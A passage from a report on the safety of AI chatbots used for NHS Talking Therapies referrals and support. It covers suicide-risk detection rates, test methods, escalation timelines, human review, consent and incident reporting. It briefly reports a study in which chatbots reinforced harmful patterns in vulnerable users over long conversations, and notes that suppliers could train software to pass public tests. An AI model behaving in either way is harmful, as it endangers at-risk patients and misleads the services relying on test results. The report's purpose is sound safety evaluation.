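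Collecting enough cases takes longer for smaller groups. If one in 20 of the patients at risk has limited English, the service sees 18 such patients a year and would need more than 16 years to collect 300 cases. Suppliers could pool cases from many services, or ask fluent speakers to write realistic ones. Until they do, a service has little reason to assume that an overall figure applies to this group.

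### No published figure for the NHS referral chatbots

No published test appears to report the sensitivity of Limbic Access or Wysa Digital Referral Assistant for detecting patients at risk. NICE considered ten sources on Limbic Access and three on Wysa, but its guidance gives no such figure. NICE's evaluation plan listed outcomes such as completion rates, time saved, satisfaction and the accuracy of the data collected, but not risk detection. The evidence NICE requested on sensitivity and specificity was for the problem descriptors that clinicians assign.

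The further studies NICE listed are unlikely to fill this gap, because their main outcomes are changes in symptoms and diagnosis, the length of assessments and waiting times. They include a randomised trial comparing two versions of Limbic Access, with 5,030 participants, and a trial of Wysa's products with 100. Most of the existing Limbic data come from the earlier Class I version, so a buyer offered a detection figure should check which version it describes.

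The companies may have unpublished results, since a supplier that lists its flag as a control in its safety case should have evidence that the flag works.

The figures that companies do publish can mislead. Wysa's *The Role of AI in Mental Health Crises*, a report on its self-help app, states that the AI detected 82% of crisis instances among 19,950 users. In the other 18%, users selected the crisis option themselves. The calculation leaves out suicidal users whom the AI missed and who did not select that option. If there were as many of them as there were people counted, the true figure would be 41%. Limbic advertises that its product will "standardise risk identification", which is a different claim from identifying risk well. A chatbot that asks everyone the same questions could miss the same kinds of patients in every service.

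### How chatbots respond to suicidal messages

Chatbots built on older language models handled very low and very high risk reasonably well, but handled the levels in between badly. In *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, Elbarbary, Alfudoul and colleagues (2026) reviewed 11 studies. In the largest, McBain and colleagues asked three general-purpose chatbots 30 questions about suicide, 100 times each. All three declined to answer the most dangerous questions, and two always answered the safest. But the chatbots did not meaningfully distinguish between the low, medium and high risk questions in between. Another study tested 29 mental health chatbots and found that none responded adequately to a suicidal crisis.

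The review excluded rule-based chatbots and software that only classifies text. Referral chatbots with scripted questions probably use rules or text classification to look for risk, so the review is more relevant to generative support chatbots.

Newer models do much better. *K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026) tested 33 language models in 125 configurations, each with the same 200 simulated patients, in conversations of up to 20 turns. The average score for clinical judgement, which includes recognising a risk, was 99.8 out of 100. The average for exploring the risk, such as asking how immediate it is and what might protect the person, was only 79.9, and the worst configuration scored 22.1. A weak model could therefore respond kindly to a suicidal patient without finding out whether they have a plan. If this happened in a referral chatbot, the clinician would receive a flag but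 have little idea how urgent the case was.

*K-Bench* also shows that a supplier has to test its exact configuration. Instructions to act as a warm source of emotional support raised the risk score in 24 of 61 comparisons and lowered it in 37. One model's score rose by 18 points and another's fell by six. Letting the models reason for longer lowered the score in 21 of 30 comparisons. The study's lead authors came from the University of Roehampton and Kivira Health, and one has since joined OpenAI, whose models are among those ranked.

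Many patients describe danger without using obvious words for it. For *Large language models for psychosocial risk assessment* (2026), Vowels, Vohra and colleagues wrote test cases from the accounts of 180 people who had experienced suicidality or self-harm, violence from a partner, or substance misuse. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet were generally accurate, but suicidality was harder for them to assess than partner violence or substance misuse. Both models are now old, one of the researchers was at Kivira Health, and the study excluded anyone currently in crisis.

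Real conversations give a better idea of how often chatbots miss patients at risk. Ash, a mental health chatbot from the American company Slingshot AI, has a separate classifier that looks for signs of suicide and self-harm in users' messages. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026), four of whose six authors worked for Slingshot, used a language model to search 20,000 conversations for the same signs. Clinicians then read the conversations that the language model had flagged and the classifier had not, and confirmed that the classifier had missed 80 cases. Both systems had flagged another 456 conversations. Even if all 456 were genuine, the classifier found no more than 85% of the true cases that the language model flagged.

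Ash gave crisis information in 77 of the 80 conversations that the classifier missed. One user in the audit had explained a private code in which shapes stood for self-harm and colours for how close they were to acting. When the user later wrote only in code, the chatbot reacted but the classifier did not, presumably because the chatbot could use the earlier explanation. Software that assesses each message separately would be unlikely to recognise such a disclosure.

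**Long conversations.** *New audit framework finds AI chatbots reinforce mental health risk patterns*, from Becker's Behavioral Health, describes a study in which researchers from universities, the UK AI Security Institute and Microsoft AI tested nine chatbots in 810 simulated conversations. They found that the chatbots could reinforce harmful patterns in users with conditions such as depression, psychosis and mania. The project's page, *SIM-VAIL*, explains that harm often emerges over several turns, which a test with single messages would miss.

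Those conversations stopped at ten turns, and the ones in *K-Bench* stopped at 20, in some cases before the model reached safety planning or referral. Twenty turns may be enough to test a referral chatbot with a fixed list of questions. These studies provide very little evidence about a support chatbot that someone uses every night for a month while on the waiting list.

### Two claims of 100% sensitivity

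Two of the studies report perfect sensitivity, but both figures are weaker evidence than they seem. In the Ash audit, clinicians also read 600 randomly chosen conversations without seeing the software's results. Six contained suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and the language model used for the audit had identified all six. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from 54% to 100%.

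Ash gave crisis information in all six conversations, and Stamatis and colleagues conclude that the rate of missed cases is probably below 0.5% (three divided by 600). A supplier could quote this figure accurately and still mislead a buyer, because it is a share of all conversations, most of which involved no risk. Only 1% of the sample contained suicidal thoughts or self-harm, so a rate of 0.5% would mean missing half of those cases. In the example service, 0.5% of referrals would be 60 patients, or one in six of those at risk.

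Glasner, Michero and Stewart (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation*, tested the classifier in Sona, another American chatbot. They are affiliated with a digital therapeutics company and the University of California, Los Angeles. The classifier flagged all 58 test dialogues that clinical experts had labelled as showing active suicidal thoughts, and wrongly flagged two of 309 others. The lower confidence limit for its sensitivity is 93.8%, and at that level the example service would still miss about 22 patients a year. The comparison dialogues excluded ambiguous cases, so the classifier would probably raise more false flags with real patients.

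The researchers then used Sona with real participants, but could not measure how many disclosures it missed. Clinicians reread conversations only from people who had reported suicidal thoughts in a questionnaire or triggered an alert. They found no further cases that needed an alert, but a missed disclosure from anyone else would not have been reviewed.

### Comparing the test methods

| Method | What testers do | Main strength | Main weakness |
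|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted vignettes | Enter messages or case descriptions written in advance | Quick to repeat, and can include rare dangers | Patients may write in ways the authors did not imagine |
| Simulated patients | Have a language model play a patient over many turns | Tests follow-up questions and gradual disclosure | The simulated patients may be unusually clear or cooperative |
| Replayed real referrals | Run past referrals through the software and compare its flags with what clinicians found | Uses patients' own words in realistic proportions | Past patients cannot answer the chatbot's new questions |
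| Silent running | Let the software process live referrals while clinicians work without seeing its flags | Closest to real use | Takes months to collect enough true cases |

Scripted vignettes are a sensible first test, because a chatbot that fails an obvious case needs no further testing. *One-shot emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) used 112 vignettes to examine how often chatbots underestimate emergencies. Its authors include staff of the UK AI Security Institute and Microsoft AI. But vignettes can become too easy. When Slingshot's researchers repeated four published tests, Ash and all six rival models scored close to 100% on two of them, so those two can no longer show which model is safer.

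Simulated patients can test a whole conversation if they behave like real patients. *K-Bench* compared its simulated conversations with 50 real ones and found similar language. However, the studies that supplied the real conversations had excluded people at risk, so the comparison doesn't show whether the simulated suicidal patients, who matter most for testing a flag, were realistic.

Suppliers can also train their software to pass a public test. *K-Bench* keeps its cases secret for this reason. *VERA-MH* (2026), a suicide safety test from the mental health company Spring Health, is public, so other researchers can check it, but developers can train their software on it. A service could have its clinicians write a small, private set of test cases and use it to assess every product it considers.

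Most of these tests also examine the language model alone. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) points out that researchers usually connect directly to the model, without the instructions and other software in the finished product. For an NHS service, the test has to include the screens that patients see and the link to the patient record, because recognising a suicidal message is useless if the flag is not delivered.

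Replaying old referrals works well for testing software that classifies free text, since the text already exists, but not for testing a generative chatbot, because a patient's next message depends on the chatbot's last reply. Old referrals also leave out people who gave up before finishing. The clinician's assessment may have taken place weeks later, when the patient's condition had changed, so it is not always a fair standard for judging the software.

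Silent running avoids most of these problems, but only if clinicians also read the unflagged referrals to find what the software missed. The example service already has a clinician reading every referral on the day it arrives, so it could run the test at little extra cost. It would need a second clinician to check disagreements the same day, because the software may flag a patient whom the first clinician overlooked, and leaving that flag unread for the sake of the study would be indefensible. Ten months of silent running would produce about 300 true cases. If the supplier changed the software during that time, the service would have to restart the count or show that the change made no difference.

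### What counts as the right answer

All of these measures depend on knowing which patients are really at risk. A laboratory can often confirm a blood test result later, but for suicide risk, testers usually have only clinicians' opinions. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), which compared *VERA-MH*'s scores with those of clinicians, treats expert judgement as the reference standard but acknowledges that getting experts to agree can be difficult.

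How much clinicians disagree depends on the question they are asked. In the Ash audit, pairs of psychologists agreed on 97% of conversations when deciding whether suicidal thoughts or self-harm were present and whether the chatbot had given crisis information. In the *K-Bench* study, six clinicians rated how severe the risk was, and any two gave the same rating for suicide only 65.7% of the time. Vowels and colleagues report that most disagreements across the four types of risk were between neighbouring categories, particularly high and imminent. This is a serious problem for a service because the choice between those two categories could decide whether someone phones the patient today or tomorrow.

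If a chatbot copied one of these clinicians perfectly, it would still disagree with a colleague about a third of the time. Anyone told that a chatbot rates suicide risk with 95% accuracy should therefore ask who set the correct answers and whether they discarded the cases they disagreed on. The figure would be more convincing if at least two clinicians labelled each case separately, and the published results showed how often they agreed and how the chatbot did on disputed cases as well as clear ones.

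Waiting to see which patients attempt suicide would not solve the problem. Some patients at risk survive because somebody phoned them, and a test based on outcomes would count the chatbot's flags for these patients as false alarms. Prediction of suicide attempts is also very poor. *K-Bench* summarises earlier research as showing that clinicians predict attempts better than chance, but that no available method predicts an individual's behaviour precisely enough. Elbarbary and colleagues cite evidence that traditional methods based on risk factors do only slightly better than chance.

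Predicting suicide is difficult partly because it is rare. If six of the 12,000 patients died by suicide within a year (an invented number), a test that identified five of them in advance with 90% specificity would also flag about 1,200 people who did not, so only about one flag in 240 would be right. No existing scale performs nearly that well, and even one that did would be useless for deciding whom to detain or turn away.

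To be useful, a chatbot only needs to recognise when a patient has disclosed something a clinician should see that day; it does not need to predict suicide. Clinicians can agree fairly well on which disclosures meet that standard, and suppliers can test whether the chatbot recognises them. The safety case should claim only that the chatbot recognises these disclosures, and the report to the clinician should avoid labels such as "low risk", which sound like a forecast. If a patient discloses nothing, the report should state only that the software found no disclosure.

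### Fixed questions as a check on free text

The ninth item of the PHQ-9 gives a service a second way to find patients at risk, because everyone is asked the same direct question. Unlike free text, which can vary without limit, the item has only four possible answers, so a tester can check the software's rule completely with five referrals, one for each answer and one with the item left blank.

A correct rule can still flag many patients. In the Sona study, any answer above "not at all" triggered an alert, which happened for 13% of the 624 people in the first group and 20.5% of the 650 in the second. The second group included only people with at least mild symptoms. At that group's rate, the example service would flag about 2,460 patients a year, of whom at most 360 (15%) would need same-day contact. Glasner and colleagues explain that the item covers passive thoughts of death as well as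 active ones. After alerts from the questionnaire or the chat, clinicians completed 71 assessments using more specific suicide questions, and 30 were negative.

A higher threshold, such as "more than half the days", could miss someone who first felt suicidal yesterday and truthfully chose "several days". It would be safer to follow any positive answer with a scripted question about whether the patient is thinking of killing themselves now, and to use both answers to decide how urgent the flag is.

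The item also provides a continuing test of the free-text software with little extra work. Whenever a patient reports suicidal thoughts in the questionnaire but the software finds nothing in their typed messages, a clinician can read the messages and decide whether it should have detected a risk. It is just as informative when a patient ticks "not at all" but writes that their family would manage better without them. A worrying result from either the questionnaire or the messages should always raise a flag, even if the other is reassuring.

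Checking both the questionnaire and the chat reduces the number of missed patients, but probably by less than a supplier might hope. If each missed 10% of the patients at risk and their errors were unrelated, together they would miss only 1%, or about four patients a year in the example service. But people who hide suicidal thoughts from a questionnaire are likely to hide them from a chatbot too. If both missed the same patients, the service would still miss 36 a year. Participants in the Sona study knew that a positive answer could lead to a phone call, and the authors suspect that some under-reported their thoughts for this reason. NHS patients might do the same if they feared they would lose their place in therapy by answering honestly.

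Some patients never see item 9. According to NICE's papers, around 97% of people who referred themselves through Limbic Access completed the additional clinical questions, so about 3% did not. The service should treat a blank answer as unknown and have someone follow it up. Item 9 doesn't cover domestic abuse or harm to other people, so a service that wants the same check for those dangers has to add its own questions.

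## Escalation pathways and human review of flagged conversations

An escalation pathway begins when the chatbot raises a flag. NHS services publish parts of theirs, mostly in procedures they wrote for ordinary referrals.

### From the flag to the phone call

The software should raise a flag if a patient gives a worrying answer to the ninth question of the PHQ-9, says they cannot stay safe, or types something that suggests danger. It should also check for risk in the feedback box at the end of the conversation, which is easier to overlook because a supplier might treat it as a satisfaction survey. NICE reports that 0.8% of the 17,931 people who left feedback on Limbic Access, or about 140 people, rated the process as unhelpful and wrote that they needed immediate human attention.

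The patient should see crisis contacts straight away, because these work even when the service is closed. Cornwall Partnership NHS Foundation Trust's *Thoughts of harm or suicide?* lists NHS 111 (option 2 for mental health), 999 for life-threatening emergencies, the Samaritans on 116 123, and Shout, a text service on 85258. Shout may be especially useful to chatbot users, because about 9% of the people who gave feedback on Limbic Access liked not having to talk to a person, and some of them would presumably not ring a helpline. The Cornwall page also invites people to refer themselves through Limbic, so some people who open the chatbot from there will already be thinking about suicide.

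Limbic Access alerts clinical staff when it flags a conversation, and a clinician reviews each case flagged by Wysa's assistant. The service still has to decide which clinician to alert and how. A shared inbox is a poor choice because everyone who opens it can assume that a colleague is dealing with the message. It is safer to alert a named duty clinician, and then a deputy if the first doesn't acknowledge the alert.

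Published time limits mostly concern ordinary referrals. In *Talking Therapies*, Boyland, Jewell and colleagues (2024) set out the procedure for Somerset's service, which takes self-referrals through a web form. South West London and St George's Mental Health NHS Trust's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives a time for first contact. Oxford Health NHS Foundation Trust's *Useful links* gives times for high-risk patients who need the adult mental health team.

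| Source | What has to happen | Published time |
|---|---|---|
| Boyland and colleagues | Staff screen a new referral | Within 1 week |
| Cornwall Partnership NHS Foundation Trust | An administrator contacts the patient to arrange an assessment | Within 5 working days |
| South West London and St George's Mental Health NHS Trust | The service contacts the patient to arrange an assessment | Usually within a day or two |
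| Oxford Health NHS Foundation Trust | The adult mental health team sees the patient | 4 hours (emergency), 7 days (urgent) or 28 days (routine) |

Somerset's screeners try to contact anyone whose referral suggests immediate risk, but under the published target they might not open the referral for a week. Staff may well look sooner, but a safety case cannot rely on that, and a coroner has already criticised slow triage elsewhere in mental health care. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Richard Whelan* (2026) concerns a man whom a housing officer referred to a mental health trust in December 2024. Nobody had acted on the referral by the time he died, and the trust could take up to 14 days to triage non-urgent referrals.

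A chatbot that asks about suicide needs limits measured in hours. These are illustrative limits for the example service, all counted from the moment the patient sends the message:

| Step | Who acts | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis contacts appear on the screen | Chatbot | Immediately |
| Duty clinician acknowledges the alert, or the deputy receives it | Duty clinician | 15 minutes |
| Someone reads the conversation | Duty clinician | 1 hour |
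| First call to the patient | Duty clinician | 2 hours |
| Two more attempts at different times | Duty clinician | 3 hours 30 minutes |
| Decision on whether to involve the crisis team or emergency services | Duty clinician and a senior colleague | 4 hours |
| Complete record, with the time of each step | Duty clinician | Same day |

If the patient has described an overdose or a plan for that night, the clinician should contact the crisis team or emergency services immediately, because waiting for three unanswered calls would be dangerous.

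Before phoning, the clinician should read what the patient typed, the answers about suicidal thoughts and staying safe, and any notes of earlier contact. The clinician should treat reassuring answers with particular care. In the coroner's report *Stephen Taylor*, Clarke (2026) found that clinicians had relied on a man's denial of immediate intent and his statement that he could keep himself safe. He had made a serious suicide attempt in 2013, and his daughter had repeatedly contacted services, including Talking Therapies, about his distress. He died two days after a telephone triage found no immediate risk. Limbic's report includes the patient's own statement about staying safe, so a reviewer could mistakenly rely on it in the same way without phoning the patient. The reviewer should also check whether a relative has been in touch, since that information will not be in the chatbot's report.

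If nobody answers, Somerset's screeners may contact the patient's GP, the local First Response crisis team or the emergency services. Under the procedure, screeners decide how many attempts to make and how long to wait between them. The procedure also has the service discharge people who do not respond to an opt-in letter within ten days, or who do not answer the phone for an agreed assessment, which could be dangerous for a flagged patient. Staff can discuss exceptions with a team leader, but it would be safer to exempt flagged patients automatically until a clinician has spoken to them or handed them over, because silence from a suicidal person may mean their condition has worsened.

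A handover can fail even when the first clinician acts correctly. In the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Shaun Hall*, a man referred himself to Talking Therapies in Northamptonshire and had a telephone assessment a week later. The practitioner was concerned enough to refer him to the urgent care team the next day. That team declined the referral, and he was found dead just over three weeks later. In the Taylor case, Clarke found that responsibility had become so diffuse across several services that perhaps none of them would take charge of the urgent risk. It would help to require the Talking Therapies service to keep responsibility for the patient until a named person in the other team accepts it.

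The receiving team also needs the information. In *William Grieve*, Serrano (2025) describes how Talking Therapies and the crisis team in Stoke both incorrectly assessed the suicide risk of a man who later died. The two teams used different record systems and could not see each other's notes. If a chatbot wrote its flag only into the Talking Therapies record, the crisis team would not see it, so the clinician has to send them the patient's own words with the referral.

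Somerset expects staff to record the outcome of every appointment the same day and complete the record within two working days. Two days is too long for a flagged patient if another team may need the notes that evening. The record should include when the patient wrote, when someone opened the flag, every attempt to call, what the patient said, and the reason for the decision.

### How much work the flags create

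The example service's chatbot raises 1,506 flags a year, or about four a day. A service open from 9am to 5pm on weekdays covers 40 of the week's 168 hours. If flags arrived evenly, 76% (about 1,150 a year) would come while the service was closed. Eleven would build up between 5pm on Friday and 9am on Monday, including two or three from patients who needed contact the same day.

Real referrals are less evenly spread. According to a sponsored article in HSJ, 40% of self-referrals to Living Well Consortium, a Talking Therapies provider in Birmingham and Solihull that uses Limbic Access, are made outside working hours. Wysa told NICE that over a third of people completed its assistant in the evening or overnight. If 40% of flags also came outside working hours, the example service would receive about 600 a year while closed. Flags may not follow the same pattern as referrals, though, because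 people who write in the middle of the night may be in more distress than those who write during the day, so each service should count its own flags by the hour.

The total seems realistic for a service of this size. Living Well Consortium receives 11,000 referrals a year and flags 12% of incoming patients for risk, close to the 12.6% in the example. The average Talking Therapies service receives about 11,800 referrals, but the Liverpool team estimated that only 4,800 to 7,400 of those would come through a chatbot. At the example's rate, the chatbot would flag about 600 to 930 of them a year.

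If reading, phoning and recording took 30 minutes per flag (an assumption), the example service would need about 14 hours of clinical time a week. Reading the 10,494 unflagged referrals could take longer. One expert told NICE that triage took three to five minutes per referral, and two others said ten minutes or more. At three to ten minutes each, the unflagged referrals would take 525 to 1,750 hours a year, or 10 to 34 hours a week. A manager looking for savings would naturally cut this reading first, but the unflagged referrals include the 18 at-risk patients the software missed.

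### Cover when the service is closed

An out-of-hours team covering the other 128 hours of the week would need at least 3.4 full-time clinicians, before allowing for leave or sickness. A single service could hardly justify that staffing for two or three flags a day. Ten similar services could share a team, which would handle roughly 16 to 32 flags a day. The team would need access to all ten services' patient records and an up-to-date list of local crisis services to avoid repeating the problem in Stoke.

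A cheaper, partial solution is for one clinician to work from 9am to 11am on Saturdays and Sundays. This would take four hours of staff time a week and cut the longest wait before someone reads a flag from 64 hours to 22. It would not meet a four-hour limit for a patient who writes on Saturday afternoon, so the service would still need another arrangement for the most urgent flags.

**Handover to a crisis team.** In a real handover, the crisis team receives the flag and phones the patient. Showing the patient a telephone number is often described as handover, but it leaves the patient to make the call. Crisis teams have good reason to be wary of accepting flags, because more than three in four in the example are false. The service could pass on only patients who confirm, when asked directly, that they are thinking of killing themselves now, and review the others the next morning. It should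 get the crisis team's written agreement before launch, including a time limit and a rule for referrals that the team declines.

The cheapest choice is to tell patients that nobody is reading their messages. The notice should give a specific time, such as "Our staff will read this at 9am on Monday", because "We will be in touch soon" might lead a suicidal patient to wait by the phone all weekend. Every service needs this notice, since even a staffed team may be slow to respond. On its own, it protects only patients who are still able to seek help elsewhere, and hopelessness can make that difficult. A service that relies on the notice alone should not lower the hazard's rating much.

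### Chatbots that patients use between sessions

An intake chatbot produces a referral that someone eventually has to open, but a support chatbot may produce nothing that anyone has to read. A patient might message it at 2am, get a reply and close the app, and their therapist might not look at the conversation before the next session.

The Digital Marketplace's *Limbic Care* describes Limbic's support app as a Class I device that uses generative AI to deliver education and activities to people who are on a waiting list or in treatment. The app is available at all hours. Limbic says that it flags and prioritises high-risk patients, and it gives clinicians a dashboard with real-time reporting. The dashboard is useful only while someone is looking at it, and a therapist with a full day of appointments is mostly unable to do so. Limbic's telephone support runs from 9am to 5pm on weekdays and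 is for help with the product, so it is no substitute for clinical cover.

| | Limbic Access (intake) | Limbic Care (support) |
|---|---|---|
| When patients use it | Usually once, at referral | Repeatedly, while waiting or in treatment |
| What staff receive | A referral with a clinical report | Information on a dashboard |
| Who would normally see a flag | Staff who screen referrals | The patient's therapist, if they have one |
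| Main danger | Staff open the referral too late | Nobody has a reason to look |

The danger is greatest for people on a waiting list, because they may not have a therapist yet. In June 2026, typical waits in Cornwall were 83 days for cognitive behavioural therapy, 128 days for one-to-one low-intensity therapy and 258 days for post-traumatic stress disorder therapy. A patient waiting for low-intensity therapy could talk to a chatbot every night for four months before meeting their therapist. The service has to make someone else responsible for these patients' flags, and the intake team is the obvious choice because it already has a duty clinician.

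Some support apps may be designed to direct patients to help without alerting staff. HTN (2025) describes an app called EMH that Coventry and Warwickshire offers people after referral. The app can identify risk indicators and direct people to the right resources. This design may be reasonable for an app that nobody monitors, provided patients understand that nobody is monitoring it. A patient who has just been through an NHS referral could easily assume that the team handling the referral also reads their conversations with the app.

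### Whether a clinician's judgement makes the tools low risk

NICE's *Committee discussion* gives the clinician's role, the other referral routes and users' high satisfaction as reasons for considering the referral chatbots low risk. One clinical expert added that the companies are responsible for managing clinical risk by complying with the digital clinical safety process.

Other routes to help, such as a telephone line, and high satisfaction scores do little to protect a suicidal patient. Someone who has told a chatbot about their suicidal thoughts may believe they have already asked for help, and so not call. Satisfaction surveys mostly reach people who finished the referral, and those people answer before anyone knows whether the service will respond in time.

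The argument is therefore strong if a clinician reads every referral on the day it arrives, because a missed flag then delays help by only a few hours. It is much weaker if no clinician sees the referral until the assessment. That wait is about 14 days in Cornwall and can be up to six weeks for lower-intensity treatment in Somerset. During that time, the software's flags in effect determine which patients get a call and which wait, even though the software has made no diagnosis.

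In NICE's papers, an expert whose service uses Limbic Access reported that the chatbot had directed 664 of 3,301 people elsewhere, so the triage clinician did not have to read their referrals. The service let the chatbot do this based on criteria for age and risk, including "immediate crisis". Sending someone in crisis to an emergency service may be right, but in those cases the software made the decision and nobody in the service checked whether the patient got there. The companies had told the committee that their technologies do not automatically exclude users.

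The assessment may also become a weaker safeguard. One service using Wysa's assistant booked 30-minute assessments, instead of its usual 60, for 91% of the patients who had answered all the clinical questions. In its comments to NICE, NHS England objected to using the tools mainly to save time and wanted clinicians to have better conversations instead. A shorter appointment may be enough for most people, but it gives the clinician less time to notice something the patient did not tell the chatbot.

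The best defence of the "low risk" conclusion is that NICE was comparing chatbots with existing practice. Submissions to Somerset's web form can also sit unread for days, and a chatbot that asks about suicide and alerts staff could well be safer than a form that does neither. This defence holds as long as the service adds the chatbot to its existing checks. If staff used to read every form and now read only the flagged referrals, the service needs evidence that the software alone misses fewer patients than the staff did.

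### Automation bias and alert fatigue

Automation bias is the tendency to accept what software presents without checking it properly. Alert fatigue is the tendency to pay less attention to alerts when most of them turn out to be false. Both can affect the same reviewer, who may then assume that an unflagged referral is safe and a flagged one is routine.

Limbic has tested something close to automation bias. Clinicians chose a patient's main problem from Limbic Access reports, with and without the questionnaires for particular anxiety disorders that the software had selected. The software had selected the correct questionnaire in 20 cases and the wrong one in another 20. Limbic told NICE that these selections did not appear to bias clinical decisions. But 20 wrong selections are too few to be reassuring, because even if none had misled a clinician, the true rate at which clinicians are misled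 could be as high as 14% (the 95% confidence limit). The test also concerned diagnosis, so it gives no direct evidence about whether the absence of a risk flag reassures people.

The effect of that reassurance could be large. The example chatbot misses 18 patients a year. If the clinician who reads the unflagged referrals notices three-quarters of them, four or five remain in the routine queue. If the clinician reads less carefully because the software found nothing, and notices only half, nine remain. The service's procedures and staffing would not change, and the hazard log would still list a daily clinical review as a control.

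Alert fatigue could lead reviewers to miss almost as many patients as the software does. The example service's reviewers see more than three false flags for every correct one. If they came to expect false alarms and wrongly dismissed 5% of the correct flags, they would miss 17 patients a year. These percentages are invented, and services will have to measure their own.

The selective presentation of information that worried NICE's experts could make both problems worse. The draft guidance had referred only to "unknown implications" for clinical decisions, and NHS England pressed NICE to say openly that the software might make a wrong diagnosis more likely. NHS England also warned that average outcomes could improve while patients with some conditions did worse. Similarly, a service might contact most flagged patients faster than before and report this as a success, while patients who describe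 danger indirectly wait longer.

A summary that reads "low mood, poor sleep, no current plan" could leave out the patient's remark about having sorted everything out for the kids. The report should therefore show the patient's own words first, with any worrying phrases highlighted, and the summary underneath. The software should also combine alerts about the same patient, so that a reviewer doesn't receive one for the questionnaire and another for the free text.

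### Sampling, second readers and audits of contact times

Services that cannot read every unflagged conversation often propose to read a sample. A sample can show how often the software misses someone at risk, but it needs to be larger than people expect. The example service has 18 patients at risk among 10,494 unflagged referrals, or one in 583. If a clinician read 500 of these referrals at random, there would be about a 40% chance of finding none of the 18, and the service might wrongly conclude that the software misses nobody. The service would have to read about 1,600 referrals a year, or 31 a week, for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

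The clinician will find more missed patients by also choosing conversations where a miss is more likely. These include unfinished conversations, blank answers to the ninth question, very high depression scores without a flag, and messages from people with limited English. The service should report these results separately from the random sample, because including them would exaggerate the overall miss rate. Someone should also read the sample within a day. A monthly review would find most missed patients too late to help them, and it would not help the thousands of people outside the sample.

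Second readers are more useful for flags that the first reader dismissed. Suppose the first reader wrongly dismisses 17 correct flags a year, and a second reader wrongly dismisses 5% of the correct flags they see. If their mistakes were unrelated, only about one correct flag a year would still be dismissed. In practice the number could be higher, because both readers may trust the same misleading summary. The second reader should therefore see the original conversation without the first reader's decision, and a senior clinician should settle disagreements the same day.

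Audits of contact times should measure from when the patient sends the message to when a clinician speaks to them. If timing starts when someone opens the flag, the figures leave out any delay before that, such as 60 hours over a weekend. Averages can also hide long delays. If a service reaches 95 patients in one hour and five in 60 hours, the average is just under four hours, and the service appears to meet a four-hour limit. It should report the longest waits and the proportion of patients contacted within the limit, with separate figures for nights and weekends. It should also count the patients it never reached, because they have no contact time and could be left out of the audit.

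A service can test the whole pathway by submitting a referral from a fictional patient late on a Saturday. Staff should know that such tests happen, but not when. The tester needs to stop the exercise before anyone calls the emergency services.

### Patients' consent and confidentiality

Staff who provide a patient's care can normally read a referral without separate consent, because the patient sent it to the service for that purpose, but they still have to be open about doing so. Somerset's procedure states that people should know what staff record about them and why. Staff there discuss confidentiality at the point of access and record the patient's consent to data sharing. NICE's scope for its evaluation added that patients should know when a service uses AI, and should be able to give the details of their problems to the clinician instead.

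Human review is harder to explain to patients using a chatbot because the conversation feels private. Some people who praised Limbic Access for letting them avoid talking to a person may not have realised that a person would read what they typed. The problem is greater with a support app, which patients may use almost like a diary. Before the first message, the service should tell patients who can read the conversation, when that person is likely to read it, and what would lead to a phone call.

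Some patients will disclose less once they know that a person may review their conversations. The researchers who tested the Sona chatbot suspected this of their own participants. Those who hold back may be the very people the service wants to find. But keeping quiet about the review would be worse, because a patient who receives an unexpected call about something they thought was private may never trust the service again, and may tell others not to. Explaining the review can also reassure patients. They might be more honest if the service told them that disclosing suicidal thoughts does not automatically mean losing their place in therapy, provided that this is true.

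Patients should also know that, if they seem to be in serious danger, staff may contact their GP, a crisis team or the emergency services without their agreement. Somerset asks permission before sending text messages or copying the GP into letters, which is sensible for routine contact. For emergencies, the pathway should specify who can decide to make contact without the patient's agreement.

A phone call could endanger a patient experiencing domestic abuse if a violent partner answers. NICE noted that people experiencing domestic abuse may avoid digital services because they worry about confidentiality. The chatbot should ask for a safe number and time to call, and the clinician should confirm who is speaking before naming the service. Voicemails and texts should not mention the referral unless the patient has agreed.

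Most people whose conversations staff sample will have disclosed nothing dangerous. Removing names would protect their privacy, but then nobody could phone a patient the software had missed. A reasonable compromise is to hide names from the reader and let a senior clinician restore them when there is concern. Reading conversations to improve the supplier's product is a different purpose, so patients should have a separate choice about it. NICE tells patients that staff might ask whether the NHS can collect details of their assessment as evidence, and that they can ask how the NHS will store and use their information.

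The service also needs to know who has opened each conversation. The Digital Marketplace lists real-time audit information for users of Limbic Care. Limbic keeps this information for at least 12 months and the product's data for five years. The audit log can show which staff looked at a conversation without good reason and when someone first read a flag. Twelve months may be too short for checking when a flag was read. The coroner's report on Richard Whelan appeared more than a year after his referral, and by then a service that kept its log for only 12 months could have lost the record of who had read what. A buyer should ask the supplier to keep the log for as long as the conversation.

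## Monitoring, incidents and software updates after launch

Section 7 of both standards covers the period after patients start using the software. The supplier and the deploying organisation must each collect safety concerns, log incidents and their resolutions, and judge whether an incident undermines the safety case. If it does, they must correct the problem and document the correction.

The incident log is separate from the hazard log, and much of the work is comparing the two. In the example service, the chatbot is expected to miss about 18 of the 360 patients at risk each year, or four or five every three months. Suppose the incident log showed 11 misses after three months. This would undermine the safety case even if nobody had come to harm, because the likelihood rating depended on the expected figure. The service would have to rate the hazard again, and might add a second reader while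 the supplier looked for the cause. A single miss might only add a new phrase to the hazard's list of causes.

### Reporting one missed patient

Suppose a patient refers herself late on a Thursday and types "I won't be a problem for much longer". The chatbot does not flag the message. The clinician who reads Friday's referrals takes it for a comment about the waiting list, so the patient joins the routine queue. Nine days later she takes an overdose and survives. She tells a therapist about the overdose at her assessment on day 14.

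The therapist first records the incident in the trust's reporting system. The entry should name the chatbot and its version, and include the conversation. Otherwise it may look like any other case of self-harm by a patient on a waiting list, and anyone who later searches for chatbot failures will not find it. The trust's system passes the record to Learn from Patient Safety Events, the national service that NHS England uses to look for patterns across providers.

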